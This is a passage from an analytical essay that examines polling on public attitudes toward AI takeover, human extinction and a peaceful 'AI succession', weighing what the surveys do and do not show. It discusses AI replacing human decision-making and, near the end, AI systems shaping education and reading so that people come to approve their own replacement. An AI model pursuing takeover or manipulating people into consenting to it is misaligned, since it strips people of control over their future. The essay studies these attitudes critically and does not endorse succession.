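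CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This sounds like machines turning on their makers, which is closer to AI taking over but still violent. In the same poll, Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. They may want slower development so that governments can make sure humans stay in charge, so this preference isn't evidence that they favour a slow replacement.

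YouGov's wording is the most neutral. In 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", which could happen with or without killing. But participants had just answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about pausing its development, which may have made them think of AI as dangerous. Asking about "extinction" would not have avoided this, since many people associate the word with disasters. In a YouGov poll (2025), 55 percent of Americans chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction.

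Concern about AI ending humanity has also divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. If these answers mainly reflected deep convictions about whether anything could replace human beings, concern probably would not have risen so much in three years among liberals alone. More likely, liberals came to see the danger as more real, or worrying about AI became part of a political outlook. Concern depends on both how likely people think an outcome is and how bad they think it would be, so a change in either can change the answers.

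None of these polls shows how people would judge a peaceful succession, because people can fear a violent one whatever they think of the successors. In the earlier example, killing everyone does harm worth 10,000 and humanity's absence adds a loss of 4,000. Someone who sees no value in AI successors would put the badness of a violent takeover at 14,000, while someone who thinks they would fully make up for humanity's absence would still put it at 10,000. Both would tell a pollster that they were very concerned, but the first would put the badness of a peaceful succession that harmed no one at 4,000 and the second would put it at zero.

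A lack of fear is equally hard to interpret. The 25 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned may think that AI will never be powerful enough. They might find the idea of machines taking humanity's place ridiculous or offensive.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI. This does not establish that the 25 percent don't care, because a voter who can name only two issues may leave out several that matter a great deal to them. Nor does it show that they have a slow and painless ending in mind, since Coleman and colleagues found that people rank preventing extinction below healthcare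 and poverty whatever the cause.

### Whether people would object if AI killed nobody

The public might object much less to AI succession if nobody died early. The sterilization experiment gives this some support, since it suggests that people's judgments about extinction depend heavily on harm to the living. Many people's opposition to AI also depends on safety. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

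In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64 percent of adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Since 30 percent chose "never", about 34 percent would accept it on those conditions. This does not show that they would accept AI succession, because an AI that people control has not taken their place. They might still object to a superhuman AI that was safe but independent.

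Beliefnet, a religion website, describes a survey in which 41 percent of young voters supported letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49 percent were strongly opposed. Thirty-five percent supported giving AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. A large minority of young people therefore seems open to handing power to AI. However, under these proposals AI would govern for the benefit of living people, and a voter might support them in the hope that humanity would last longer.

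The opposite inference is that most people would object to AI succession even if no one were killed. The Blue Rose results support this, as does a poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. They may want control only for protection from harm, or they may also think that humans should decide their own future.

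Participants in Bryson Gillette's survey judged extinction and milder outcomes separately, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the share who called each one a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The last two columns show the results for the 24 percent who scored high on a test of their knowledge of current AI's abilities and the 15 percent who scored low.

| Possible result of superhuman AI | All adults | High scores | Low scores |
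|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

Almost as many people objected to AI replacing human decisions as to extinction. If killing were all that mattered to them, the figures in the third and fourth rows would be much lower than in the first. But the figures only count objectors and don't measure how strongly they object. A person who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than losing control would still call both good reasons.

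Some participants may not have considered each item separately. The low scorers gave nearly the same answer to every item, and 23 percent of all adults called potential extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. That is more than three times the share of Americans who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good. Some of that 23 percent may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, while others may have chosen "bad" because extinction itself is bad. The high scorers distinguished more between the items, so their answers are more informative. They were 13 points less likely to object to changed values than to extinction, but only 4 points less likely to object to AI replacing human decisions.

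The evidence is therefore stronger for the second inference, at least for the years in which people would live alongside AI that had taken over. Most Americans seem to object to losing control even when the question doesn't mention killing. The pollsters didn't ask whether they would also mind AI carrying on after the last human had died peacefully.

### Tolerating the steps and accepting the outcome

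A successionist might reply that people's behaviour is better evidence than their answers. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew survey which found that Americans are using AI more than ever, even though most have a negative view of it. If they keep handing over tasks to AI, perhaps they are gradually accepting AI succession.

But a person who hands over a task is choosing whether to use AI for that task. Suppose each handover brings benefits worth 50, but after twenty of them people can no longer take anything back and eventually lose humanity's whole future, worth 4,000 in the earlier example. Someone who hears about one handover sees a gain of 50, while someone who hears about all twenty sees gains of 1,000 and a loss of 4,000. The same person could consistently accept the first proposal and reject the second, because only the second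 includes the loss.

Refusing a single step may also be pointless. A translator who gives up AI will probably lose clients to translators who use it, and AI will advance just as quickly. She may therefore use it every day and still vote to ban it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 46 percent of adults used AI tools at least weekly, and 64 percent wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was proven safe, so at least 10 percent must have been in both groups. People can also go along with a change without expecting good results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17 percent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42 percent expect a negative one.

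People also attach conditions to the steps that could lead to AI succession. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both the AI and a human. These people accept AI in the clinic partly because a person will still be there. AI succession would eventually remove that person, so accepting the tool doesn't show that they would accept succession.

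People might still come to approve of AI succession. Each generation would grow up with more capable AI than the last, and the one that handed over to AI might do so gladly. Human beings have always changed, as the Vox article points out, and earlier generations would have rejected much of what people now value. It would be odd if the objections of Americans polled in 2026 ruled out succession for the next thousand years.

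People's later approval of AI succession would carry weight if they could still refuse it. It would carry much less if AI systems had taught them, chosen what they read and made any other way of life impractical. The AI systems would then have helped produce even sincere approval, as in Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario.
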